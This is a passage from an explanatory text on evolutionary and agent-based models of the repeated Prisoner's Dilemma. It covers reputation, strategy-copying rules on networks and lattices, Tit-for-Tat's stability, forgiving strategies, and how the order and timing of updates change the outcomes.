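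In another experiment, any agent could choose any other as its partner. When agents could see only their opponent's last move, telling them who the opponent was reduced cooperation. Fewer than 30% of those games ended in mutual cooperation, compared with more than half when agents could see the last five or ten moves. Son and colleagues suggest that a defector only needs to learn how to exploit the partner it has chosen, while a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against many different agents.

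This isn't evidence against partner memory. The agents knew whom they were playing, but they saw only that opponent's last move against anyone, with no separate record of its last move against them.

When agents had no names, those that could see five or ten past moves took longer to reach high cooperation than those that could see only one. Retaliators had more defections in their histories than unconditional cooperators did, so defectors could avoid them and choose easier victims.

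With a fuller record, an agent could distinguish punishment from unprovoked defection. In 2002, Ord and Blair proposed a model in which players can see past games between every pair. An agent with this information could check whether its partner's last defection was against someone who had defected first and, if so, decide not to punish it.

Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, use a simpler way to avoid punishing the punishers. Their agents form a good opinion of anyone they see cooperate, and a bad opinion of anyone who defects against them while they cooperate. If both defect, opinions stay the same. If public memory followed this rule, Tit-for-Tat agents in the ring with one Defector could defect against it without damaging their own records, and would go on cooperating with each other. Random agents would still cause trouble, because a Tit-for-Tat agent that punished one for an earlier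 defection would get a bad record if the Random agent happened to cooperate in that round.

Wu and Silva tested their system with 15 learning agents, which they divided into new groups of five each round. Each agent made one move against its whole group and averaged its opinions with those of other agents within a certain distance. The agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds, while agents without reputations learned to defect.

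However, the system also rewarded a good reputation directly, by adding each agent's reputation, between −1 and 1, to its payoff in every round. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting instead of cooperating gains 1 point, but an agent that steadily exploits cooperators can lose up to 2 points in reputation. The bonus alone could therefore make cooperation worthwhile, even if nobody retaliated. How far opinions spread made little difference to cooperation. Wu and Silva suggest this is because agents changed groups so often that they soon knew most of the others from their own experience.

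## What happens when agents copy successful neighbours

The learning agents just described responded to their own payoffs, but agents can also copy neighbours who do better, which spreads a strategy across the network. In the ring CDRTCDRT from the section on position (C for Cooperator, D for Defector, R for Random, T for Tit-for-Tat), each Defector sits between a Cooperator and a Random agent. It earns 4 points a game for the whole run when strategies are fixed, but when agents can copy, its neighbours soon become Defectors too and its payoff falls.

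Suppose every agent on that ring plays 200 games with each neighbour, then adopts the strategy of its more successful neighbour if that neighbour's average score is higher than its own. All agents switch at the same time before starting new matches, and Random agents are assumed to get exactly their expected score. After one round of copying, the ring is DDDTDDDT. Each Tit-for-Tat agent now has two Defector neighbours and averages 0.995, while the Defectors beside it average 1.01, so the next round of copying leaves only Defectors.

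In the other three rings from that section (CCDDRRTT, CCTTDDRR and CCDDTTRR), Tit-for-Tat takes over all eight nodes. The two Tit-for-Tat agents start next to each other and each earns 3 points a game from the other, so even with a Defector on its other side, each averages about 2. A Defector that has run out of agents to exploit averages about 1 and switches. Cooperators had the highest average in CCTTDDRR when strategies were fixed, but with copying they die out because they copy a Random neighbour that exploits them and earns 3.13.

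### Rules for copying

Copying the best neighbour leaves nothing to chance except ties. Most other rules make success only more likely to spread:

- **Pairwise comparison:** An agent picks one neighbour at random and compares scores. In a common version, it switches with probability 1/(1 + exp[(own score − neighbour's score)/K]), where K sets how much chance matters. With K = 0.1, it copies a neighbour with an equal score half the time and one that is 0.1 points ahead 73% of the time.
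- **Birth-death:** The program picks an agent from the whole network with probability proportional to its score, and a copy of that agent replaces a random neighbour.
- **Death-birth:** A random agent gives up its strategy and takes over a neighbour's, with probability proportional to the neighbours' scores. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* interprets this as social learning.
- **Imitation updating:** This works like death-birth, except that the agent's own strategy also competes and may win.

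These rules can produce opposite results from the same scores. Suppose Tit-for-Tat agents fill one half of a long ring, Defectors fill the other half, and each match lasts two games. Away from the border, Tit-for-Tat agents average 3 and Defectors average 1. At the border, the Tit-for-Tat agent averages 1.75 and the Defector averages 2.

| Rule | Scores that decide the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
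| Best neighbour | The border Tit-for-Tat agent sees a Tit-for-Tat agent with 3 and a Defector with 2. The border Defector sees nobody above its own 2. | Nothing changes |
| Pairwise comparison, birth-death | 1.75 for Tit-for-Tat against 2 for Defector | Defectors advance |
| Death-birth | 3 against 2 for the Tit-for-Tat agent's place, 1.75 against 1 for the Defector's | Tit-for-Tat advances |

Imitation updating also favours Tit-for-Tat here. With n games per match, the Tit-for-Tat agent at the border averages a payoff of 2 − 0.5/n per game, and the Defector at the border averages 1 + 2/n. Tit-for-Tat therefore earns more when n is greater than 2.5, and it then advances under all of these rules. Under death-birth updating, it advances even if each match is a single game, in which it plays exactly like a Cooperator.

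### Axelrod's grid

Axelrod tested copying with the 63 programs from the second tournament. Each program filled four cells of a grid 14 cells high and 18 wide, and the edges wrapped around so that every cell had four neighbours. A cell's score was the average of its program's tournament scores against the four neighbouring programs. Each cell then copied its highest-scoring neighbour if that neighbour had outscored it. Axelrod repeated the simulation ten times with different random placements.

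Every run stopped changing after 11 to 24 generations, when the only programs left were ones that never defect first. All cells then cooperated with all their neighbours and scored the same, so no cell had a higher-scoring neighbour to copy. Random, which started with four cells like the other programs, was among those that died out.

Tit-for-Tat grew from four cells to an average of 17, but five other programs did better. The most successful, written by Rudy Nydegger, averaged 40 cells, although it had come only 31st in the tournament. It chose its moves from a table based on the previous three games. With five of the 24 programs that were not nice, it could respond to a defection so that the other program would "apologize", as Axelrod puts it, and Nydegger's program then scored more than it would have from mutual cooperation. No other nice program achieved this with more than two opponents.

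In the tournament, poor results against the other programs that were not nice cancelled this advantage. On the grid, a cell with one apologetic neighbour and three nice ones would usually outscore all its neighbours and all of their neighbours, so it could convert up to four cells at once. A cell can lose only itself, however low its score. A program with more varied results therefore does better than one with the same average and steadier results when agents copy their best neighbour.

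Defector's results vary a lot too, but it soon runs out of Cooperators to exploit. Nydegger's program could keep its gains because its copies cooperated with each other and with the other nice programs.

### Why a stable strategy also resists invasion on a grid

Axelrod calls a strategy "collectively stable" if no single newcomer can invade it. Tit-for-Tat is collectively stable only if the probability w of another game is at least as large as both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). Under the standard payoffs these are 0.5 and 0.67, so partners must expect to play at least three games. Keeping out Defector requires a w of at least 0.5, keeping out Random requires at least 0.57, and keeping out a strategy that alternates between defection and cooperation requires at least 0.67.

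Axelrod's Proposition 8 states that a collectively stable strategy is also "territorially stable", meaning that a single newcomer on the grid cannot eventually convert every cell. The proof assumes that cells copy their best neighbour, and it has three steps:

1. All the newcomer's neighbours are natives. Because the native strategy is collectively stable, the newcomer scores no more than a native that has only native neighbours.
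2. Each of the newcomer's neighbours has another neighbour that is a native with only native neighbours.
3. Each of them therefore sees a native that scores at least as well as the newcomer, and has no reason to copy the newcomer instead.

Axelrod's version assumes that the newcomer scores strictly less. If the scores tie exactly, a neighbour might pick the newcomer by chance.

If games are too short for Tit-for-Tat to be collectively stable, the grid may not protect it. Axelrod shows this with w = 1/3 and payoffs of T = 56, R = 29, P = 6 and S = 0. A lone Defector averages 59 points per match, while Tit-for-Tat agents average 43.5 against each other. The Defector's four neighbours copy it in the first generation, and by the nineteenth, Defectors have spread in an intricate pattern with islands of Tit-for-Tat between them.

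The proof also depends on the shape of the network. In an appendix, Axelrod extends it from the grid to any network that is "not too highly interconnected", which means that every node must have a neighbour's neighbour outside its own neighbourhood. A star fails this condition even though it has as few edges as a connected network can have, because the hub's neighbours have no other neighbours.

When a Defector at the hub of a star plays ten games with each outer Tit-for-Tat agent, the hub averages 1.4 points a game and the outer agents average 0.9. The outer agents can copy only the hub, so they all become Defectors and everyone earns 1 point a game from then on. The same happens in matches of any finite length, no matter how stable Tit-for-Tat is in a mixed population. If the Defector starts on an outer node of a star with four outer nodes, it averages 1.4 and the hub averages 2.48, so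 the Defector switches to Tit-for-Tat.

One extra agent can be enough to stop Defectors from taking over a star. Suppose a Defector at the hub has four Tit-for-Tat neighbours, and one of them is also connected to an extra Tit-for-Tat agent. The neighbour with the extra connection averages 1.95, more than the hub's 1.4, so the hub switches to Tit-for-Tat. At the same time, the other three neighbours become Defectors. In the next generation, the hub averages 1.425 and the three new Defectors average 1.4, so they copy the hub and every agent plays Tit-for-Tat.

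Step 2 of the proof has to hold for every neighbour of the newcomer. It often fails on networks with many agents of degree one, because those agents copy their only neighbour whenever it does better than they do.

### Tit-for-Tat against Defector on lattices

Proposition 8 concerns one newcomer and one copying rule. Nakamaru, Matsuda and Iwasa (1997), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in a Lattice-Structured Population*, mixed Tit-for-Tat and Defector agents in various proportions, with the standard payoffs and a different copying rule. The higher an agent's total score, the less likely it was to die. When an agent died, a copy of a random neighbour took its place, whatever that neighbour's score.

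In a large population where anyone can meet anyone, Tit-for-Tat does better than Defector only if its share of the population exceeds (1 − w)/(3w − 1). This is impossible when w is below 0.5. When w is above 0.5, Tit-for-Tat can persist once it is common enough, but a few Tit-for-Tat agents can never spread among Defectors.

On a ring of 500 agents, the starting shares no longer affected which strategy took over. Tit-for-Tat took over whenever w was above 0.6 and Defector whenever w was below 0.6, whether Tit-for-Tat started with 10% of the places or 90%. Agents with the same strategy quickly formed long runs, and after that only the agents at the borders could change strategy. When w is 0.6, a match lasts 2.5 games on average, and at that length the border Tit-for-Tat agent in the example above scores the same as the border Defector.

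The ring helps Tit-for-Tat when the strategy is rare but hurts it when it is common. When w is 0.55, a single Defector among Tit-for-Tat agents averages 2.8 points a game. Tit-for-Tat agents further away average 3, but the Defector's two neighbours average only 1.78. If these neighbours copied their best neighbour, they would stay with Tit-for-Tat. In this model, however, they die about 1.5 times as fast as the Defector, and when one dies, the Defector has an even chance of filling the place. Nakamaru and colleagues call this an advantage of spite, since an agent can spread by harming its neighbours even if it would not score well enough to spread in a mixed population.

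A lattice with eight neighbours per agent gave results between those of the ring and the mixed population. According to an approximation that tracks pairs of neighbours, Tit-for-Tat resists rare Defectors when w is above about 0.49 and spreads from a small minority when w is above about 0.77, or just over four expected games. Between these two values, the winner depends on the starting mix. On a 100 by 100 lattice with w = 0.6, Tit-for-Tat won all 50 runs when it started with 70% or 90% of the places, and Defector won when Tit-for-Tat started with half or fewer. The starting mix matters because the lattice is finite. On an infinite lattice, each strategy would dominate some region by chance, and the winner would depend on how the borders between regions moved.

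### How the conditions depend on the copying rule

In *Direct reciprocity on graphs*, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007) derived conditions for large networks in which every agent has the same number of neighbours, k ≥ 3. They assumed weak selection, meaning scores only slightly affect who copies whom. Cooperating lowers an agent's score by c and raises its partner's by b. The table shows how large b/c must be in each case.

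| | Mixed population | Birth-death or pairwise comparison | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat resists rare Defectors | 1/w | (k − w)/(w(k − 1)) | (k² − w)/(w(k² − k − 1) + k) |
| Rare Tit-for-Tat agents spread | never | (k(1 − w) + w)/w | (k² − w(k² − k − 1))/(k + w) |

With three neighbours and w = 0.5, Tit-for-Tat resists Defectors if the benefit-to-cost ratio is above 2.5 under birth-death updating or 1.55 under death-birth updating, compared with 2 in a mixed population. To spread from a small minority, it needs a ratio above 4 under birth-death or 1.86 under death-birth.

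A weaker condition is that a single Tit-for-Tat agent has a better chance of taking over than it would if scores had no effect. With the same k and w, this requires a ratio of 4 in a mixed population, 3.25 under birth-death and 1.72 under death-birth. Imitation updating has the same qualitative effect as death-birth, making every one of these conditions easier to meet than in a mixed population.

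The standard payoffs don't fit this cost-and-benefit form, because T − R and P − S differ. Ohtsuki and Nowak's method works for any payoffs, however. Applied to the standard ones, it gives the following minimum numbers of games per match:

| Neighbours | Birth-death: resists Defectors | Birth-death: spreads when rare | Death-birth: resists Defectors | Death-birth: spreads when rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
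| 4 | 2.17 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 2.07 | 5.5 | 1.75 | 3.28 |
| 20 | 2.03 | 11.5 | 1.90 | 9.12 |
| Everyone | 2 | never | 2 | never |

A network helps Tit-for-Tat most when it is rare, which is also when it does worst in a mixed population. This benefit shrinks as agents get more neighbours. With 20 neighbours, Tit-for-Tat needs long matches to spread from a small minority under either rule.

When two strategies compete, the birth-death and pairwise comparison rules help whichever would do better in an equal mix of them. Under the standard payoffs, they help Defector against Tit-for-Tat in matches shorter than 2.5 games and Tit-for-Tat in longer ones. Without this effect, two games would be enough for Tit-for-Tat to resist Defectors. The rules therefore make resisting slightly harder, but they make it easier for Tit-for-Tat to spread when it is rare.

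Death-birth helps in both situations because the agents competing for a place are often not neighbours of each other. In the ring example, the border Defector competed with a Tit-for-Tat agent that it had never exploited and that was earning the full 3 points.

If each pair plays only once, Tit-for-Tat acts as a Cooperator, and the copying rule matters even more. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* gives the known conditions for regular networks. Cooperation prevails when b/c exceeds k under death-birth updating and k + 2 under imitation updating, but never under birth-death updating. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, show that under birth-death no starting arrangement of Cooperators and Defectors changes this. With repeated play, Tit-for-Tat can spread under birth-death if matches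 are long enough.

Ohtsuki and Nowak also let the error rate rise with the number of neighbours, assuming that an agent with more neighbours has more to remember. In one version, Tit-for-Tat makes the wrong move a quarter of the time with ten neighbours and almost half the time with very many. Even in endlessly repeated games under death-birth updating, the ratio needed to favour a single Tit-for-Tat agent rises from 1.29 with three neighbours to 2.79 with ten and 23.5 with a hundred.

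A recent result covers networks of any shape and more strategies than these two. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, let agents choose among all deterministic rules that depend only on the partner's last move, including Cooperator, Defector and Tit-for-Tat. Agents copied neighbours by a version of death-birth and occasionally tried a random rule. If τ is the value of b/c above which cooperation prevails on a network when each pair plays once, endless play without errors lowers it to

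(5τ + 1)/(τ + 5).

A network with a τ of 10 then needs a ratio of only 3.4. The new threshold stays below 5 however large τ is. If rules can also depend on the agent's own last move, the ratio this network needs falls to 1.9.

Any error rate above zero removes the whole benefit for rules based only on the partner's last move, and the threshold returns to τ. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that two Tit-for-Tat agents who make rare mistakes end up cooperating only half the time. The favourable figures above for Tit-for-Tat on networks therefore depend on short matches or error-free play.

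### When Tit-for-Tat has to pay for its memory

With no Defectors or Random agents around, Tit-for-Tat and Cooperator earn the same, so neither displaces the other. This changes if keeping track of partners costs something. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Phase diagrams for three-strategy evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games on regular graphs*, gave Tit-for-Tat a monitoring cost c for every partner and ignored its loss in the first game with a Defector. The payoffs, with a temptation b between 1 and 2, were:

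| | against Cooperator | against Defector | against Tit-for-Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Defector** | b | 0 | 0 |
| **Tit-for-Tat** | 1 − c | −c | 1 − c |

Each agent had four neighbours, added up its payoffs from them and spread its strategy by pairwise comparison with K = 0.1.

The three strategies can displace one another in a cycle. Cooperators spread among Tit-for-Tat agents because they avoid the monitoring cost. Defectors spread among Cooperators if the temptation is high enough. Groups of Tit-for-Tat agents spread among Defectors because they cooperate with each other and give the Defectors nothing. For example, each agent in a square block of four Tit-for-Tat agents has two Tit-for-Tat neighbours and two Defector neighbours, and scores a total of 2 − 4c. The Defectors around the block score 0, so the Tit-for-Tat agents do better as long as c is below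 0.5.

On the square lattice, all three strategies survived together if the monitoring cost was low enough. With b = 1.99, almost the highest temptation in the model, they coexisted at costs below 0.468, nearly half the reward for mutual cooperation. Without Tit-for-Tat, Cooperators died out at much lower temptations. Cooperators therefore needed Tit-for-Tat to survive at higher temptations, even though they kept displacing it.

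Tit-for-Tat could survive a higher monitoring cost when the temptation to defect, b, was higher. A higher b helps Defectors displace Cooperators, which leaves more Defectors for Tit-for-Tat to displace. Szolnoki and colleagues note that in such cycles, an advantage for one strategy typically benefits mainly the strategy that displaces it.

On random networks where every agent also had four neighbours, the strategies' shares could oscillate instead of settling. At high temptations, each strategy in turn took over almost the whole network. Small changes in cost could start or stop the oscillations. With b = 1.6, the shares oscillated at a cost of 0.01, were steady at 0.08, oscillated again between 0.125 and 0.17, and were steady again at 0.25. At still higher costs, only Defectors remained.

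These swings brought strategies so close to extinction that some died out by chance even in networks of 25 million agents. Szolnoki and colleagues prevented this by giving a few agents a random strategy after each step. Without these random changes, one strategy would probably die out early on a network of a few thousand agents, ending the cycle. If Tit-for-Tat died out first and the temptation to defect was high, Defectors would win. If Defectors died out first, Cooperators would gradually replace Tit-for-Tat.

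### More forgiving versions on a grid

Errors hurt strict Tit-for-Tat, so a version that forgives some defections might spread better. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared 121 strategies that differ only in how likely they are to cooperate after a partner cooperates and after a partner defects. These probabilities ranged from 0.01 to 0.99, so no strategy's response was certain.

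In a mixed population, strategies close to Defector led at first. By about the 250th generation, a nearly strict Tit-for-Tat had displaced them. It was then replaced by versions that forgave 10%, then 20%, then 30% of defections. This reproduced a result that Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund had published in 1992, in which the winning strategy forgave a third of defections.

Grim then put the same strategies on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, where each cell copied its most successful neighbour. When forgiving strategies won, the winner usually forgave only 10% of defections, partly because the grid was small. In the mixed population, the version that forgave 30% had shrunk to less than a trillionth of its original share before it recovered. On a grid of 10,000 cells, it would have died out long before then. When Grim changed how strategies entered the grid to compensate for this, the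 most successful version forgave two defections out of three.

That much forgiveness would be dangerous in a mixed population. A Defector would average 3.67 points a game against agents using such a strategy, while those agents would earn only 3 against each other. On a grid, the damage can stay local. If each cell has eight neighbours and nobody makes mistakes, a lone Defector converts all eight. The best-placed Defectors in the resulting block average only 2.67, while forgiving agents a little further away still earn 3. The agents next to the block copy those forgiving agents, so the Defectors spread no further.

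Forgiving strategies don't win on every grid, however. In *Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity*, Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues (2013) also let agents differ in how they respond to cooperation and defection, on a lattice with four neighbours per agent. With T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, almost all agents ended up cooperating. The surviving strategies were close to strict Tit-for-Tat: they nearly always returned cooperation and hardly ever forgave a defection. Early in the run, defection spread and eliminated the more lenient agents, and then clusters of reciprocators spread and replaced the defectors. The payoffs, the copying rule and the way strategies entered the grid all differed from Grim's, so we can't tell from the two results which of these differences determines how well forgiving strategies do.

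### Clusters or lasting partners

Two features of a lattice could explain why cooperation does well there. Groups of cooperators can be compact, because neighbours often share other neighbours or are linked by another short path, and agents keep the same partners. A random network with fixed edges also has lasting partners but has few compact groups, so comparing it with a lattice makes it possible to separate the two effects.

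In *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, Axelrod (2000) reports simulations with Michael Cohen and Rick Riolo in which random networks could sustain cooperation as long as relationships were fixed. Cooperation could even persist when agents only tended to interact with others who resembled them in some arbitrary trait.

Ohtsuki and Nowak's conditions support the same conclusion, because they depend on the number of neighbours, the expected number of games and the copying rule, but not on how closely an agent's neighbours are connected to each other. The three strategies in the monitoring-cost model could also coexist on both lattices and random networks, although the oscillations appeared only on random networks.

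Tit-for-Tat benefits when agents keep the same partners. It can respond to a partner's earlier moves within a match, and its agents stay next to the neighbours that copied them from one round of copying to the next. If partners changed after every round of copying, the population would be mixed again, and Tit-for-Tat could resist Defectors but not spread from a small minority.

Compact groups matter more for Cooperators without memory, because these agents have no other protection from Defectors. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) examines Nowak and May's one-game model on random networks where all agents have the same number of neighbours. These networks lack the geometry that lets compact blocks form on a lattice. As the temptation rises, the share of cooperators moves through a series of plateaus, whose levels depend sensitively on the network and the details of updating.

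## When the order of play matters

The order in which pairs of agents play does not affect their expected scores if agents keep their strategies, Tit-for-Tat keeps a separate record for each partner, both players in a game move simultaneously, and no agent drops out. Each pair's moves then depend only on that pair's earlier games. A program can finish one pair's games before starting the next pair's, or mix them in any way, without changing the expected scores, as long as each pair still plays the same number of games.

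With Random agents, changing the order of games can change the scores in a single run, even when it doesn't affect averages over many runs. Most programs take all their random numbers from one stream, so the order determines which numbers each Random agent gets.

### Moving second

If one agent in each game moves first and the other sees that move before choosing, "copy the last move" can refer to the partner's move in the current game or in the previous one. LaPorte, Pracher and Pal (2026), in *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity*, call the rule that copies the current game's move COPY and reserve the name Tit-for-Tat for the rule that copies the previous game's move. A programmer can accidentally turn Tit-for-Tat into COPY by storing each move as soon as an agent makes it, because a Tit-for-Tat agent that moves second will then copy the current move.

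A Defector can never exploit an agent that does this. Against Random, however, the agent earns less than ordinary Tit-for-Tat. The agent and Random always make the same move, so half their games are mutual cooperation and half are mutual defection, and the agent averages 2.0 instead of 2.25. The average is lower because R + P is less than T + S.

| Tit-for-Tat's average over n games | Simultaneous moves | Moving second, copying the current move |
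|---|---|---|
| Against Cooperator or Tit-for-Tat | 3 | 3 |
| Against Defector | 1 − 1/n | 1 |
| Against Random | 2.25 − 0.75/n | 2 |
| Equal mix, n = 1 | 1.88 | 2.25 |
| Equal mix, very long matches | 2.31 | 2.25 |

In an equal mix, Tit-for-Tat does better moving second when matches last fewer than seven games and worse when they last longer. Defector still comes first with 2.50.

LaPorte and colleagues point out that seeing a deterministic partner's move gives a player no new options, since the player could have predicted that move from earlier games. Tit-for-Tat still gains from seeing the move in its first game against a Defector, because it has no advance information about its partner's strategy.

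### Taking turns

Much of the research on sequential moves uses the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players take turns deciding whether to help each other. *The alternating prisoner's dilemma* (Sigmund and Nowak, 1994) reports that strategies that respond only to the partner's last move earn the same overall payoff whether moves are alternating or simultaneous. All four fixed strategies are of this kind, so the difference between 2.25 and 2.0 against Random seems to contradict this result.

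The order of play affects the average score because, under the standard payoffs, T + S does not equal R + P. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park, Nowak and Hilbe, 2022) assumes that helping always lowers the giver's payoff by one fixed amount and raises the receiver's by another. This makes the two sums equal, so it doesn't matter how successive moves are grouped into games. If Random and Tit-for-Tat take turns, they produce the same string of moves whoever counts as the leader. Under the standard payoffs, however, the average depends on the grouping. When each of Random's moves is grouped with the reply that follows it, the two moves always match and the average is 2.0. When it is grouped with the Tit-for-Tat move before it, the two are independent and the average is 2.25.

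Mistakes also have a different effect when players take turns. If one of two Tit-for-Tat agents defects by mistake, the other copies it, the first copies that, and both keep defecting until another mistake. They never alternate between exploiting and being exploited. With the standard payoffs and rare mistakes, they spend half their games in mutual cooperation and half in mutual defection, so they average 2.0 instead of the 2.25 they would get from simultaneous moves.

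Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculated payoffs for matches of 100 moves each, with a cost of 1, a benefit of 3 and a 5% error rate. Two Tit-for-Tat players get 104.5 points each, while two Cooperators get 190. With simultaneous moves, the Tit-for-Tat players would get 109, so the mistakes do most of the damage and taking turns adds only a little. In an equal mix of Cooperators, Defectors and Tit-for-Tat players, this is enough to change the winner:

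| Average points per match | No errors | 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 133 | 101 |
| Defector | 101 | 105 |
| Cooperator | 100 | 96 |

Strategies that forgive do better. Forgiver answers a defection with one defection and then cooperates again, even if the partner has defected a second time. It gets 174.8 points against a copy of itself. Zagorsky and colleagues evolved populations that began as random mixtures of 26 simple strategies, and 77% of the populations settled into a mix with 83% Forgiver and 4% Tit-for-Tat.

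Earlier simulations also favoured forgiveness. In Sigmund and Nowak's, alternating play led towards Generous Tit-for-Tat, whereas simultaneous play often led to Pavlov. Marcus Frean's simulations from the same year led to a rule that retaliates when exploited but often cooperates again after mutual defection.

Park and colleagues found that when nobody made mistakes, almost the same amount of cooperation evolved whether players moved simultaneously or took turns. With a 2% error rate, less cooperation evolved when players took turns. Cooperation was also less likely to evolve when chance decided who moved next than when turns alternated strictly. On a lattice, simultaneous play ended with everyone cooperating, but some alternating runs ended with cooperators and defectors coexisting.

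### Who plays first when records are public

With public memory, Tit-for-Tat copies a neighbour's latest move against anyone, so the order of games matters even if the two players in each game move simultaneously. Suppose a Defector and two Tit-for-Tat agents, A and B, form a chain with A in the middle. Each round has two games, Defector against A and A against B, and every record starts as C. In the table, DC means the first agent named defected and the second cooperated.

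| Round | Defector–A, then A–B | A–B, then Defector–A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DC, CC | CC, DC |
| 2 | DD, CD | CC, DD |
| 3 | DD, DD | CD, DD |
| 4 | DD, DD | DD, DD |

A punishes the Defector in round 2, which gives A a bad record. If A plays B next, B defects against A in the same round. If A plays B before the Defector, B doesn't respond until round 3, so A and B cooperate for one more game. After four rounds, A has 8 points and B has 10 if A plays the Defector first, compared with 10 and 12 if A plays B first. The difference then stays at 2 points for each agent however long they play.

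The effect is permanent if a Cooperator sits at the other end of the chain, next to B. In any fixed order, A plays the Defector once and B plays the Cooperator once between consecutive games of A against B. Once A has begun to punish the Defector, A therefore always has a bad record when it meets B, while B has a good one. From the third round at the latest, A cooperates and B defects in every game between them.

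| Order of the three games | A's average against B | B's average against A |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 5 |
| Shuffled every round | 0.97 | 3.83 |
| Each game drawn at random, independently | 1.50 | 3.17 |
| Any order, with partner memory | 3 | 3 |

A and B follow the same rule and, in the long run, play each other equally often under all these schedules. A modeller who saw only the fixed-order scores might greatly overestimate the value of a place next to a Cooperator.

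### Switching together or one at a time

When agents copy successful neighbours, they can switch strategy all at once or one at a time. On the ring CDRTCDRT, switching all at once left only Defectors. Now suppose the agents switch one at a time, and everyone's score is recalculated from new matches after each switch.

If the agents take their turns from left to right, Tit-for-Tat takes over the whole ring by the 17th turn. If they go from right to left, Defector takes over by the 13th. In the left-to-right order, the first Cooperator becomes a Defector before the first Random agent has its turn. The Defector between them has one fewer agent to exploit, so its average drops from 4 to 2. The Random agent therefore copies its Tit-for-Tat neighbour, which averages 2.62. This puts two Tit-for-Tat agents side by side, and the strategy spreads from there. In the right-to-left order, both Random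 agents have their turns while the Defectors next to them still average 4, so both Random agents become Defectors.

The best-known dispute about simultaneous switching concerns Nowak and May's grid. The textbook chapter *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma* explains how to rebuild it. Every agent plays its eight neighbours and itself, with T = 1.85, R = 1 and P = S = 0, and then all agents simultaneously copy their highest-scoring neighbour. Clusters of Cooperators and Defectors keep growing, colliding and breaking up, and for most starting arrangements the share of Cooperators fluctuates around 32%.

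To make agents switch simultaneously, the program stores two strategies for each agent, the one it has just played and the one it will play next. If it stored only one, agents later in the sequence could copy a neighbour's new strategy because of the score the neighbour had earned with its old one.

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance repeated one of Nowak and May's experiments, which starts with a single Defector at the centre of a 99 by 99 grid of Cooperators. When all agents could switch strategy at the same time, they got the same symmetrical pattern as Nowak and May. When at most one agent switched at a time and scores changed continuously, every agent was a Defector within about a hundred generations. They argued that results from simultaneous switching might not apply to real societies, which have no clock that makes everyone act together.

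A long, straight border between a block of Defectors and a block of Cooperators shows the reason for the difference. With T = 1.85, each Defector on the border has three Cooperator neighbours and scores 5.55, while each Cooperator on the border scores 6. If all agents switch simultaneously, the front row of Defectors becomes Cooperators. If only one switches, the Defectors on either side of it gain a fourth Cooperator neighbour and score 7.4. The nearby Cooperators now score at most 7, so these Defectors don't switch, and the new Cooperator will become a Defector again if its turn comes before anything else changes. So Cooperators can't advance across a straight border one at a time. Defectors can still advance at the corners of their block, where a Defector has five Cooperator neighbours and scores 9.25, just above the 9 points of a Cooperator surrounded by Cooperators.

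This explanation works only for a narrow range of temptations. Defectors advance at corners only if 5T is greater than 9, so T must be above 1.8. If T is below 1.75, 4T is less than 7, and Cooperators can push back a straight border even when agents update one at a time. Huberman and Glance's result is therefore a good reason to distrust the exact patterns and the 32%, but it does not show that cooperation on a grid generally requires agents to update simultaneously.

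Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that Cooperators and Defectors can also coexist when agents switch one at a time. A companion paper, *More Spatial Games*, compared discrete with continuous time, deterministic with random copying, and regular with random layouts. It reports that the strategy with the higher average payoff can steadily decline to extinction on such networks. Many of the copying results in the previous section also come from models in which agents switch one at a time, and Tit-for-Tat could spread in several of those models.

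Saif and Gade (2009), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*, studied schemes between updating all agents at once and updating them one at a time. They found evidence of a first-order phase transition, in which the outcome changes abruptly rather than gradually. Huberman and Glance also had agents switch strategies one at a time based on outdated scores, and found that longer delays ended in more cooperation.

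Agents can update one at a time in different ways. In the textbook's next chapter, *Robustness and fragility*, agents revise their strategies one after another within the same time step. Other programs draw an agent at random for each update, so with as many draws as agents, about 37% of the agents get no turn and 26% get two or more.

Whether simultaneous or one-at-a-time switching produces more cooperation depends on the game and the copying rule. EvoLudo, a collection of interactive tutorials, shows this with the Snowdrift game, where, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a defector is better than mutual defection. When agents on a lattice switch simultaneously, they cooperate about 10% of the time, compared with 30% in a mixed population with the same payoffs. The lattice increases cooperation when agents switch one at a time.

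### Epstein's model and its replication

Order also matters when agents can run out of resources. With Kejriwal and Luo's payoffs, a Cooperator with 3 points left that plays a Defector first goes bankrupt before it can play its Cooperator neighbour. If it plays the Cooperator first, it has 1 point left after both games and can continue.

Epstein's *Zones of Cooperation in Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma* models agents that can die in this way. The model starts with 100 agents, each randomly assigned to be a Cooperator or a Defector, on a 30 by 30 grid whose edges wrap around. On its turn, an agent moves to a random adjacent site and plays a random neighbour. The payoffs are T = 6, R = 5, P = −5 and S = −6. An agent dies when its accumulated payoff falls below zero. If its wealth exceeds 10 and a neighbouring site is free, it has a child there with the same strategy and gives the child 6 points.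 Agents act one at a time, in an order that changes after every cycle.

Cooperators come to occupy most of the grid without memory of past games. In 30 runs, an average of 779 Cooperators and 121 Defectors remained after 500 cycles, and the number of Cooperators ranged from 752 to 806. With a maximum age of 100 cycles, the averages were 784 Cooperators and 99 Defectors. Defectors that meet only each other soon die, which clears space for Cooperators. When Epstein added 6 to every payoff, agents could no longer die from playing games, and Defectors took over.

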